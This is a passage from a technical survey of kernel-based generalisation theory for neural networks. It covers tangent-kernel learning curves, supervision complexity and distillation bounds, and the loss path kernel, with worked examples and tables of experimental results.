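Wei and colleagues ran the most demanding test because they took their kernels from networks that people use. They computed each network's tangent kernel from the gradients at its current weights, then did ridge regression with that kernel. Four of the five networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the kernel method had a test error of 6.7%, compared with 4.3% for continuing to train the whole network and 14.0% for regression on its last layer alone.

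More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true loss in both relative and absolute terms, including when the gap between training and test error was large. The table shows how the estimates correlate with the true loss across sample sizes and ridges, and the exponent b for which the loss with the best ridge scales as n^b. The norm measure is ‖f‖/√n, which is proportional to the norm term of the trace bound when the kernel has a constant diagonal.

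| Data and network | Correlation, cross-validation estimate | Correlation, norm measure | True exponent b | b from the estimate | b from the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | −0.584 | −0.166 | −0.192 | +0.121 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | −0.641 | −0.162 | −0.182 | +0.044 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | −0.507 | −0.124 | −0.124 | +0.166 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | −0.786 | – | – | – |
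| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | −0.483 | −0.099 | −0.085 | +0.188 |

In every row, the norm measure rises as the predictor improves, when it should fall. The bounds for trained networks did the same in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments. Label noise cannot be the main reason, since fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that the true labelling function has an effectively infinite norm, so each increase in sample size reveals more of it.

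In their analysis, supervision complexity is still useful for measuring how well a kernel suits a task. They assume that the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1−g) and that the squared weight of the target on the ith feature falls as i^(−h). The loss then falls as n^(−(g+h)). The growth of tr K⁻¹ with n gives g, and the value of yᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y gives h.

For CIFAR-10 and an untrained network, g is 0.535 and h is −0.468, which predicts an exponent of −0.066, close to the measured −0.059. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, g is 0.270 and h is −0.089, which predicts −0.181, compared with a measured −0.162. Ten times as much data therefore lowers the loss by 13% with the untrained network's kernel and by 31% with the pretrained network's. Pretraining makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly, which on its own would make the loss fall more slowly as data is added, but it also moves the target towards eigenfunctions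 with large eigenvalues, and this effect is larger.

### Learning curves from raw data statistics

All these predictions require computing a kernel matrix. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) instead predicted the learning curve from the covariance matrix of the inputs and a decomposition of the target into polynomials.

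The method applies to kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated together, such as the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. Let γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its principal directions and z₁, z₂, … the rescaled coordinates along them. The proposed approximation treats each eigenfunction as a product of Hermite polynomials (z, (z² − 1)/√2 and so on) in these coordinates. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree m is the product of the corresponding variances, each raised to the degree of its polynomial, times a constant c_m that depends on the kernel.

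For a wide Gaussian kernel of width w, c_m is proportional to 1/w^(2m). If w² = 10, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5, the eigenvalues of z₁, z₂, the quadratic function of z₁ and the product z₁z₂ are respectively 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 times that of the constant function. The kernel learns these functions in that order as n grows. The learnability formula then gives the test error from the eigenvalues.

Karkada and colleagues proved that the approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits, one of which is a very wide Gaussian kernel. Real images are not Gaussian, so the researchers estimated the target's coefficients by making the polynomials orthogonal on the actual data, one at a time. The predicted curves matched the measured ones on CIFAR-5m (a large set of images similar to CIFAR-10), SVHN and ImageNet, both for polynomial targets and for two-class versions of real labels. They could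 also predict how many examples a kernel needs to reach a squared loss of 0.5 on a given polynomial of ImageNet images, including the constant factor.

The approximation breaks down when the kernel is too narrow for the data. It also breaks down for the Laplacian and ReLU tangent kernels when the data have too few dimensions for all inputs to have nearly the same length. Finally, it breaks down when the data are far from Gaussian. The fit worsens from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, so the theory works best on the most complicated images.

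The learnability equations are still in use. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) uses them as its main piece of existing theory and cites more than ten earlier works on them from statistical physics and statistics.

### What the estimates do not guarantee

An estimate of test error can be 20% too high even on a simple problem. Suppose the inputs are random points on an interval, the target is smooth, the labels have noise of variance σ², and the kernel is Laplacian with no ridge. Mallinar and colleagues note that, with many points, the interpolant is almost a straight line between neighbouring training points. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbours with noise e₁ and e₂, its error is (1 − t)e₁ + te₂, and the mean square of this error over the noise and t is 2σ²/3. Adding the noise in new labels gives an expected loss of about 1.67σ², whereas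 the power-law formula gives 2σ².

The estimate ρ₀ does far worse on this problem. By chance, some training points with different labels lie very close together, and the interpolant needs very large weights of opposite signs to fit them. These weights affect predictions only in the tiny gap between the two points, but they dominate yᵀK⁻²y. The smallest gap among n random points shrinks like 1/n², and a rough calculation suggests that ρ₀ then grows like n/(ln n)², while the true loss stays at 1.67σ². Exact leave-one-out cross-validation still works because it divides each weight by its own diagonal entry of K⁻¹, which is just as large. ρ₀ fails because it averages these entries. The theorem of Misiakiewicz and Saeed does not apply, since in one dimension the small eigenvalues do not add an almost constant diagonal to K.

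One cannot prove from K and y that a data set is free of such problems. Wei and colleagues say that their random-matrix assumption cannot be verified directly because it involves the unknown distribution. They could only check that their measurements were consistent with the assumption.

Even when the assumptions hold, ρ varies from sample to sample. In the two-cluster example with independent 5% label noise, the number of flipped labels has a standard deviation of about 7, and a change of that size shifts ρ by about 0.025. Unlike a bound, ρ has no confidence term to cover this variation. ρ also estimates the squared loss, not the error rate.

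The derivations also assume that the kernel does not depend on the training labels. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) drops this assumption and adjusts a network's weights to minimise ρ for its tangent kernel. Across various settings, the resulting kernel method predicted better than both a normally trained network and that network's tangent kernel, which is good evidence for ρ as a training objective. However, the minimised value of ρ is no longer a fair estimate of the test error, because the search favours kernels for which ρ happens to be too low. A held-out test set avoids this problem, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to examples that were not used to choose the kernel.

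## Changing the targets: supervision complexity and distillation, 2023

The bounds and estimates so far take the labels as given, but a practitioner can also change the targets. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher, instead of the labels in the data set. Cristian Buciluă and colleagues introduced the method in 2006 to compress large models into small ones, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2015. Distilled students usually predict better than students trained on the labels. *On information captured by neural networks* explains that this is surprising because the teacher usually learned from the same data set, so its predictions contain no information that the data set lacks.

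In a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed that the teacher's predictions help because they are easier to fit. They measured how hard a set of targets is to fit by its supervision complexity, yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the student's kernel matrix.

### A bound that contains the targets

Supervision complexity is the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant. It also limits the norm of functions that do not interpolate. Let f* minimise

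(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

over the RKHS, where λ is positive and the loss ℓ is never negative and is zero when the prediction equals the target. The minimum-norm interpolant has no loss, so its value on this objective is (λ/2)yᵀK⁻¹y. The minimiser f* does at least as well, and its value is at least (λ/2)‖f*‖², because the loss cannot be negative. Therefore

‖f*‖² ≤ yᵀK⁻¹y.

This covers ridge regression and the support vector machine, but not the cross-entropy loss with ordinary labels, which stays above zero for every finite prediction.

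The binary theorem of Harutyunyan and colleagues puts this limit into the margin bound. The targets yᵢ can be any real numbers, and their signs give the classes. Let κ be the largest value of k(x, x), and fix the margin γ in advance. If K is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ every solution f* satisfies

P(y f*(x) ≤ 0) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(sign(yᵢ) f*(xᵢ)) + (2√(yᵀK⁻¹y) + 2)√(tr K)/(γn) + 3√( ln(2M₀/δ) / 2n ),

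where M₀ is γ√n/(2√κ), rounded up. The margin loss is the same as in the margin theorem of 2002. In the norm term, supervision complexity replaces the fixed budget, and the confidence term now includes the cost of a union bound over the norm budgets 1, 2, …, M₀. The proof rounds the norm up to the next whole number, which accounts for the extra 2 in the norm term.

In the two-cluster example with clean labels, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum-norm interpolant has zero margin loss. The norm term is (2 × 1.58 + 2) × 0.0316, or 0.16. There are 16 budgets, so the confidence term is 0.17. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate below 0.33, and the true error rate is 0. With flipped labels, the bound is 2.19.

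The proof has a small gap. It assumes that the norm term exceeds 1 for every budget above M₀, so it leaves those budgets out. The assumption holds if k(x, x) is the same for all inputs, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. If k(x, x) varies, as it does for the tangent kernels of most practical networks, the trace of K is smaller than nκ and the list of budgets may stop too early. Replacing κ in M₀ with the smallest value of k(x, x) fixes this. Even if that value is 100 times smaller than κ, the confidence term in the example only rises from 0.17 to 0.20.

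### Uninformative inputs, uninformative labels and small targets

Harutyunyan and colleagues describe two cases in which the theorem gives a poor bound. In the first, K is diagonal, so the kernel finds no similarity between different inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(1/n)√( yᵀK⁻¹y · tr K ) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ|.

For labels of ±1, the right side is 1, so at γ = 1 the norm term is at least 2 for any number of examples. The left side is 1 for the identity matrix. For a diagonal matrix with 500 entries of 1 and 500 entries of 4, the left side is 1.25 and the norm term is 2.6.

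In the second case the labels are random and independent of the inputs, which is the extreme case of the trace bound's noise floor. The norm term again does not shrink as n grows.

The bound should be vacuous in both cases, since nothing can be learned from a diagonal kernel or from random labels. The theorem works less well between these extremes, as the flipped labels in the two-cluster example showed.

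Scaling down all the targets does not improve the bound, even though it reduces yᵀK⁻¹y. Multiplying every target by 0.1 divides the norm of the interpolant by 10, but it also divides every prediction by 10. With clean labels and γ still at 1, each training point then has a margin loss of 0.9, and the bound rises from 0.33 to 1.14. Choosing γ = 0.1 instead removes the margin loss, but the norm term is then divided by 0.1. This cancels the reduction in the norm and multiplies the extra 2 from rounding by 10, so the bound is 0.87.

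### More than two classes

With d classes, the kernel takes values in d by d matrices, K has nd rows, and the target for each example is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. In the printed version of the multiclass theorem, the norm term is

4d(yᵀK⁻¹y + 1)√(tr K)/(γn),

with no square root over the supervision complexity. The proof does not support this form directly. It bounds the complexity of a ball of radius M, which gives 4dM√(tr K)/(γn), and then refers to the argument for two classes, in which M is √(yᵀK⁻¹y) rounded up. The result should therefore be

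4d(√(yᵀK⁻¹y) + 1)√(tr K)/(γn).

The printed inequality is still true, because a square root rounded up to a whole number is never more than the original number plus 1, but it is much weaker. In the two-cluster example with flipped labels, treated as a problem with two output classes, the norm term at a margin just below 1 is about 8 with the square root and about 171 without it. The printed version also has a worse dependence on the scale of the kernel, because multiplying K by a constant leaves the product of √(yᵀK⁻¹y) and √(tr K) unchanged but changes the product without the first root. Harutyunyan's dissertation repeats the printed version.

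Even with the square root, the factor of 4d makes the theorem weak when there are many classes. Suppose that the kernel treats the classes independently and alike, and that k(x, x) is the same for all inputs. A function with a margin of γ on even one training example must then have a norm of at least γ/√(2κ), so the norm term is at least 4d√(d/2n), whatever the targets are. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 50,000 training images, this minimum is 12.6. The bound cannot drop below 1 until n exceeds 8d³, which is 8 million images for CIFAR-100 but only 8,000 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

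### Training on a teacher's predictions

In the two-class case, the teacher g outputs a number whose sign gives the predicted class and whose size expresses confidence. The student's target is

yᵢ = 2/(1 + exp(−g(xᵢ)/τ)) − 1,

which lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ controls how soft the targets are. A teacher output of 4 gives a target of 0.96 at τ = 1 and 0.46 at τ = 4.

If the student misclassifies an input, then either the teacher also misclassifies it or the two disagree. The student's error rate is therefore at most the teacher's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The binary theorem bounds the rate of disagreement, with the teacher's predictions in the role of the labels. The distillation bound is

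student's error ≤ teacher's error + student's margin loss against the teacher's predictions + (2√(yᵀK⁻¹y) + 2)√(tr K)/(γn) + 3√( ln(2M₀/δ) / 2n ).

A good teacher is accurate, and its predictions have low complexity under the student's kernel but are large enough to give the student a margin. The bound includes all of the teacher's error, so it cannot show that a student will do better than its teacher.

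In the two-cluster example with 25 labels flipped per cluster, suppose a teacher predicts +0.9 throughout one cluster and −0.9 throughout the other. Newly drawn labels have the same 5% noise, so the teacher's error is 0.05. Replacing the training labels with the teacher's predictions cuts yᵀK⁻¹y from 952 to 2.0. The table also includes the noisy labels multiplied by 0.9, which is the two-class version of label smoothing, a common technique that moves every label slightly towards the other classes without a teacher.

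| Targets | yᵀK⁻¹y | Margin γ | Bound on the error rate | Prediction on a new point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, ±1 | 952 | 1 | 2.19 | ±0.90 |
| Flipped labels, shrunk to ±0.9 | 771 | 0.9 | 2.19 | ±0.81 |
| Teacher's predictions, ±0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.39 | ±0.90 |

The teacher's targets help because they correct the 50 wrong labels. Label smoothing does not correct them, and the bound stays the same. The last column shows that the student trained on the teacher's predictions and the one trained on the flipped labels make identical predictions on new points. This limits the explanation, because distillation in this example improves the guarantee from vacuous to informative without improving the model.

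The proof assumes that the teacher is fixed before the student's training set is drawn. One such teacher is the interpolant of a second sample of 1,000 points with the same label noise. It fits its own wrong labels exactly but predicts about ±0.9 on the student's inputs, which were not in its training sample. A teacher that interpolated the student's own sample would return the 1,000 original labels, including the wrong ones, and the complexity would still be 952. A teacher trained on the student's sample with the ridge penalty of Hu and colleagues' method gives targets with a complexity of 2.3. The distillation bound does not cover this teacher because it shares the student's training set, as teachers usually do in practice.

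Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, allow the teacher and student to share a training set. They compare two random processes, the teacher learning from the real data and the student learning from the same inputs with labels the teacher made. Their upper bound on the student's average generalisation gap is the teacher's gap plus σ√(2D), where σ measures how much the teacher's gap fluctuates and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two processes, a standard measure of how far apart their distributions are.

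Li and He's bound does not replace the earlier one for soft targets. The divergence D is infinite if the teacher's labels include values that real labels never take. In the two-cluster example, real labels are ±1 and the teacher's are ±0.9, so the bound is vacuous. Li and He avoid this in their worked example by adding the same Gaussian noise to the teacher's labels as to the real ones. One also cannot compute D from a training set, whereas one can compute yᵀK⁻¹y.

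### Experiments with temperature and teacher checkpoints

The bound suggests giving the student easy targets first and harder ones later. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions early in training, so copies of the teacher saved during training, called checkpoints, provide such a sequence. Harutyunyan and colleagues train the student on these checkpoints in order, one per epoch, and call this online distillation. In ordinary, or offline, distillation, the student learns from the fully trained teacher throughout. Both students train for the same number of epochs.

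They tested the two methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and a binary version of CIFAR-100 that separates the first 50 classes from the last 50. The weakest student was LeNet-5x8, a 1998 convolutional network with its hidden layers widened eightfold. The other students, ResNet-20, MobileNet-V3-35 and VGG-16, were newer image classifiers. Student training did not use the data set labels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The higher temperature is 2 for Tiny ImageNet and 4 for the other data sets.

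| Data set | Teacher → student | Labels only | Offline, τ = 1 | Offline, higher τ | Online, higher τ | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 → LeNet-5x8 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 → LeNet-5x8 | 47.3 | 50.1 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 → ResNet-20 | 67.7 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-101 → VGG-16 | 48.6 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
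| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet-V3-125 → MobileNet-V3-35 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 60.2 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| Binary CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 → LeNet-5x8 | 71.5 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| Binary CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 → ResNet-20 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 77.9 |

Raising the temperature helped in every row. Following the checkpoints helped most when the student was much weaker than the teacher. On CIFAR-100 it added 6 points for LeNet-5x8 but nothing for ResNet-20. In the last row the student slightly outperformed its teacher, which the distillation bound cannot explain.

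The checkpoints need not be frequent. For LeNet-5x8 on CIFAR-100, using one checkpoint every 16 epochs instead of every epoch lowered the accuracy from 66.1% to 65.4%, and using one every 128 epochs lowered it to 61.3%. Adding the data set labels to the training objective did not help, and accuracy fell to 59.0% when the labels had 80% of the weight.

The binary results are evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that distillation works only by conveying which classes resemble each other, since a binary task has only one other class. Each of the two classes contains 50 kinds of object, and the teacher's confidence may still reveal something about them.

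### Why temperature changes the complexity

Shrinking all targets by the same factor does not improve the bound, so any benefit from temperature must come from changing their relative sizes. Take two inputs with teacher outputs of 1 and 8. Their targets are 0.46 and 1.00 at τ = 1, and 0.12 and 0.76 at τ = 4. At low temperatures nearly all targets are close to ±1, so they jump sharply at the boundary between the classes. At high temperatures they are almost proportional to the teacher's outputs, which usually change more gradually, so a smooth kernel can fit them with a smaller norm. The drawback is a smaller margin on inputs where the teacher is uncertain. With γ = 0.5, the margin loss on the first input is 0.08 at τ = 1 and 0.75 at τ = 4.

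Harutyunyan and colleagues measured this effect on LeNet-5x8 after 25 epochs of training on binary CIFAR-100. The complexity of the teacher's predictions fell as the temperature rose, even after they divided it by the length of the target vector. They also found much lower complexity in the predictions of teachers whose training had stopped early. This may explain why, as Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan observed in 2019, such teachers sometimes produce better students despite being less accurate.

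Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, compared distillation with label smoothing for students that saw only part of the data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a student trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy. Label smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. With the full data set, the student trained on labels reached 74.4%, and the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points. Smoothing helped very little, as the kernel theory predicts for two classes. The large gain from distillation also came from the teacher's training on the whole data set, which meant its predictions contained information from the nine tenths of the examples that the student never saw. In the distillation bound, this appears as a low teacher error.

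They also found that the gains shrank when hard class labels replaced the teacher's soft predictions, especially when data were scarce, and grew at higher temperatures. Both results fit the complexity explanation, although other explanations of soft targets predict them too.

### The kernel at the start and the kernel during training

The theorem applies to a kernel chosen before the training set is drawn. For a neural network, the natural choice is the tangent kernel at the random initial weights. The theorem then covers the linearised network trained with the squared loss, with yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) as the targets, because the linearised network adds a function from the RKHS to its initial predictions f₀. This extends the two-layer bound of Arora and colleagues to linearised networks of any depth, using the kernel of the actual network instead of its infinite-width limit.

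The measurements mostly concern other kernels. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained LeNet-5x8 on the labels of binary CIFAR-100 with the squared loss and recomputed its tangent kernel at successive stages. At each stage, with f the current predictions, they calculated

(1/n)√( (y − f)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f) · tr K ),

which is half the norm term at γ = 1, apart from the rounding. They used 4,096 test images, because the kernel on the training images becomes aligned with the training labels as the network learns, which would make the labels look easier than they are.

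At initialisation, the data set labels and the fully trained teacher's predictions were about as complex as random labels. This is the only point at which the measurement matches the theorem's assumptions, and targets this complex make the bound vacuous. The complexity of both targets then fell as the network trained and rose again as it began to overfit. The complexity of the changing teacher's predictions rose gradually and stayed well below that of the other two targets for most of the training.

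At later stages the theorem does not apply to the network that the researchers trained, because the network's kernel depends on the training labels. The kernel is independent of the 4,096 test images, so a bound computed from them is valid if one linearises the network at that stage and trains it on those images, but nobody uses such a network. The theorem also excludes training with cross-entropy, which produced most of the accuracies in the table. The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 and binary experiments with the squared loss and found a similar pattern. With online distillation at τ = 4, for example, LeNet-5x8 reached 87.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6% with cross-entropy.

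The theorem's setting cannot explain any benefit from online distillation if training continues until the student fits its targets. In a linearised network, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions given by the n training gradients. Only one reachable set of weights fits the final targets exactly, so the earlier targets do not affect the result. Any lasting benefit from the checkpoints must come from incomplete fitting or from changes in the kernel. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that an early teacher's simple predictions align with the weak student's kernel, and that learning them improves the kernel so that the student can then learn more complex patterns.

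*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) isolated an effect of this kind on a task with no label noise. Each input has 100 coordinates equal to ±1, and the label depends on the product of six of them, so the main difficulty is finding the six. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed flat for about 10 million steps and then rose suddenly. During the rise, its predictions were correlated with each of the six coordinates, which helped the student find them. The correlations faded as training continued.

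A student that learned from one checkpoint in the middle of this rise, and then from the final teacher, reached 100% accuracy. Checkpoints from the beginning or end of the rise did not work. The temperature was 0.0001, which made the targets almost hard labels, so their softness cannot have been the cause. Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that this kind of distillation needs fewer examples than learning from the final teacher alone. They attribute the benefit to faster feature learning, whereas the 2023 account concerns how well the student generalises from a fixed training set.

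Harutyunyan and colleagues also compared the tangent kernels of the teacher and student after training. They measured similarity by multiplying both kernel matrices by the same random vectors and averaging the cosine of the angle between the results. Across all their experiments, students whose kernels were more similar to the teacher's had higher test accuracy, and online distillation produced more similar kernels than offline distillation. Test accuracy had no clear relationship with how often the student agreed with the teacher on training images. Lanzillotta and colleagues, who measured agreement on test images and varied the amount of data, did find a strong correlation between agreement and the gain from distillation.

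They also compared kernels built from the networks' internal features. For image classifiers, distillation made the student's kernel much more similar to the teacher's than training on labels did, especially with little data. For language models, the similarity was often lower with distillation than with training on labels, although distillation still improved the students. Student image classifiers therefore tend to perform better when their kernels are more similar to the teacher's, but this correlation does not show that the kernel is the cause, and it does not hold for language models.

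## When the kernel changes during training, 2018 to 2026

The kernel bounds for neural networks assume lazy training, in which the kernel barely changes. The kernel of a practical network changes a lot during training, and this usually helps. Trained image classifiers far outperform the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks, and Wei, Hu and Steinhardt found that pretraining improves a network's kernel.

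These comparisons don't settle whether a better use of the initial kernel could eliminate the difference, but a theorem shows that it can't for one artificial problem.

### A problem that the tangent kernel learns slowly

In *Regularization Matters* (2020, first version 2018), Wei, Lee and colleagues compared a two-layer ReLU network with its own tangent kernel. Each input has d coordinates, and only the first two carry information about the label. For half of the inputs, the label is +1, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is 0. For the other half, the label is −1, the first coordinate is 0, and the second is +1 or −1 at random. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

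No single coordinate correlates with the label, so a linear classifier is useless. Four ReLU units, however, compute the label exactly:

max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂| = y.

In the theorem, the network minimises the logistic loss, a standard classification loss, plus a very small penalty on the squared weights. Its error rate is then at most a constant times √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough to make it small. (One sentence of the formal theorem gives d² instead of d, but the error bound and the abstract both give d.) For the kernel, if n is at most d², then with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵ every function of the form Σᵢ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x) has an error rate above some fixed positive constant.

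The second part covers every choice of the coefficients β, so a ridge penalty, early stopping or a support vector machine cannot help. Extra width cannot help either, because k is already the kernel of an infinitely wide network.

A rough calculation shows where d² comes from. With the simpler kernel (xᵀx′)², a classifier can score a new input by adding its similarities to the positive examples and subtracting its similarities to the negative ones. The noise coordinates contribute a sum of d − 2 random signs to xᵀx′. The signal coordinates contribute ±1 if the two inputs belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. The squared inner product therefore averages d − 1 within a class and d − 2 between classes, a difference of 1, but its standard deviation for a single pair is about √2·d. Over n examples, the difference adds up to n/2 and the standard deviation grows to about √(2n)·d. The two are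 equal at n = 8d², which is 80,000 examples in 100 dimensions.

The tangent kernel has the same weakness because it treats all directions of the input space alike. The label equals x₁² − x₂², but the kernel method must use its examples to estimate a coefficient for each of the roughly d²/2 products of two coordinates. A network can instead move its weights towards the two useful coordinates, after which the noise hardly affects its output.

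Wei and colleagues proved the network's half of the theorem with a margin bound. When the penalty is small enough, the network that minimises the penalised loss has the largest margin, relative to the size of its weights, of any network with the same architecture. Four units are enough for a large margin, and adding units cannot lower the maximum, so the guarantee does not weaken with width. For the kernel's half, they bounded the error from below directly, by showing that any function the kernel method builds from so few examples must rely heavily on the noise coordinates. Showing that the kernel has a small margin would not have been enough, because that only makes the upper bound vacuous and does not prove that the error is high.

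The theorem describes the best possible solution of the penalised problem, which ordinary training may not find. A second theorem shows that gradient descent with added noise finds this solution in a polynomial number of steps for infinitely wide two-layer networks. Its smoothness assumptions exclude ReLU units, so it does not cover the ReLU networks in the first theorem. In experiments on synthetic data, networks with the penalty predicted better than those without it.

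### A kernel built from the training path

If the kernel changes, one option is to add up its values along the way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, did this with the loss path kernel, which Yilan Chen and others had introduced in 2023. Let z stand for an example, label included, and let ℓ(w, z) be the loss on z of a network with weights w. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for a time T. The kernel is

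K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇ℓ(w(t), z), ∇ℓ(w(t), z′)⟩ dt,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. Two examples are similar if, over the course of training, the weight changes that lowered the loss on one also tended to lower it on the other. Unlike the tangent kernel, this kernel uses gradients of the loss, so it depends on the labels.

The definition leads to an exact formula for the trained network. Under gradient flow the weights move at the rate −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ), so the loss on any example z changes at the rate −(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(w, z), ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ)⟩. Integrating over time gives

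ℓ(w(T), z) = ℓ(w(0), z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K_T(z, zᵢ).

The final loss is therefore the initial loss plus a kernel predictor whose weights all equal −1/n. The squared norm of that predictor is (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ K_T(zᵢ, zⱼ). Averaging the formula over the training examples shows that this equals the decrease in training loss.

The kernel itself depends on the sample, so the trace bound does not apply to it directly. The 2023 bound dealt with this by allowing for every kernel that training could have produced from any sample. If B is the norm budget, the complexity is at most

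(B/n) √( largest trace + Σ over i ≠ j of Δ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ),

where Δ is half the range of values that the kernel can take at a pair of examples. Chen and colleagues list three defects of this bound. Nobody can compute a maximum over infinitely many kernels. The sum of the Δ terms can be of order n², in which case the bound does not shrink with more data. Finally, evaluating the bound requires data sets other than the training set.

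The 2025 paper narrows the class by showing that similar samples lead to similar kernels. The proof assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that both the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate as the weights move. Changing one training example then moves the final weights only slightly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most

Γ + ε + 3√( ln(4n/δ) / 2n ), where

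Γ = (2/n) √( L̂(w(0)) − L̂(w(T)) ) · √( Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)‖² dt ).

Γ has the same form as the norm term in the trace bound. The first root is the norm, which is at most 1 because the loss is bounded. The second is the square root of the trace of K_T on the training set. To compute Γ, one records the gradient norm of every training example throughout training. The remainder ε has unspecified constants.

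When the tangent kernel stays fixed, Γ can be computed from kernel regression. With the loss ½(f(x) − y)², the training loss falls by 1/2 and the integrals add up to (n/2)·yᵀK⁻¹y, so Γ = √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), which is half the norm term of the margin bound. In the two-cluster example, Γ is 0.05 for the clean labels, 0.98 for the flipped labels and 2.23 for the random ones. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5, so a value of 0.98 guarantees nothing useful. When the network trained on the flipped labels has learned 99% of the cluster component, Γ is only 0.07. As the network goes on to fit the wrong labels, Γ rises to 0.98, while the true gap rises from about 0 to 0.095.

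Any advantage over the older bounds must therefore come from a kernel that changes. Chen and colleagues work out one such case, in which the inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian and the label depends only on an input's position along one unknown direction. A two-layer network first finds the direction, then fits the label as a function of position along it. Γ vanishes once n is well above d^(s/2 + 2), where s measures how hard the direction is to detect. Kernel methods need about d^p examples if the function is a polynomial of degree p.

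The comparison favours the network only for complicated curves. For a quadratic curve with s = p = 2, the bound needs d³ examples, while the kernel needs d². The network can also have a small gap without having learned anything. At the penalty strength required here, the earlier theorem this case relies on assumes at least d^(s+2) examples to show that training finds the direction.

The experiments compare Γ with the true gap. A two-layer network with 400 hidden units learned to tell cats from dogs in 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Γ and the gap both rose at first and then levelled off, and both increased with the share of random labels. A well-known bound based on the norms of the weights came to 12,557 for the same network, far above Γ. Γ also followed the gap for a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10. The paper plots these values but does not tabulate them, and it computes Γ but not ε. The networks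 used the logistic loss or a similar one, which has no upper limit, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

### What a kernel known after training can explain

The formula for the final loss holds for any smooth model, data set and training time. This includes networks that memorise random labels, so the formula alone cannot explain why some networks predict well on new data.

Choosing a kernel after seeing the labels can lead to a false explanation of generalisation. Suppose the labels y are 1,000 random signs and K = yyᵀ plus a tiny multiple of the identity. The supervision complexity of those labels is then about 1, and the norm term of the margin bound is about 0.06. If we treated this kernel as fixed in advance, the theorem would guarantee good predictions of new random labels, which is impossible.

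The stability argument in the 2025 proof guards against this, because a kernel that hardly depends on any single example cannot encode the whole label vector. The guarantee weakens as the training time T grows. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the limit on how far changing one example can move the weights grows exponentially with T. With 50,000 examples and all constants equal to 1, the limit is 0.006 at T = 5 and about 19,000 at T = 20.

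For longer training, the proof falls back on a remainder ε of order √(T/n), which is also the largest order that Γ can reach. This order depends on the labels only through the training time. Once T is proportional to n, the remainder no longer shrinks with more data. Chen and colleagues report that Γ captures the overfitting that begins at about this point, but their evidence there is the correlation in their plots, because the theorem no longer gives a guarantee.

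The minibatch version has a remainder of order T/√n. For 200 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 with a step size of 0.1, T is about 7,800 and the remainder is about 35, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Someone with no data to spare for a held-out set could still monitor Γ to decide when to stop training. Its formula also suggests that fast convergence and shrinking gradients go with good predictions, which experiments can test. But the final value of Γ is known only after the run, whereas yᵀK⁻¹y for a fixed kernel can be computed before training to predict which labels will be hard to learn. After the run, a held-out test set gives a reliable guarantee, whatever happened during training.

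### Unfitted noise and fitted noise

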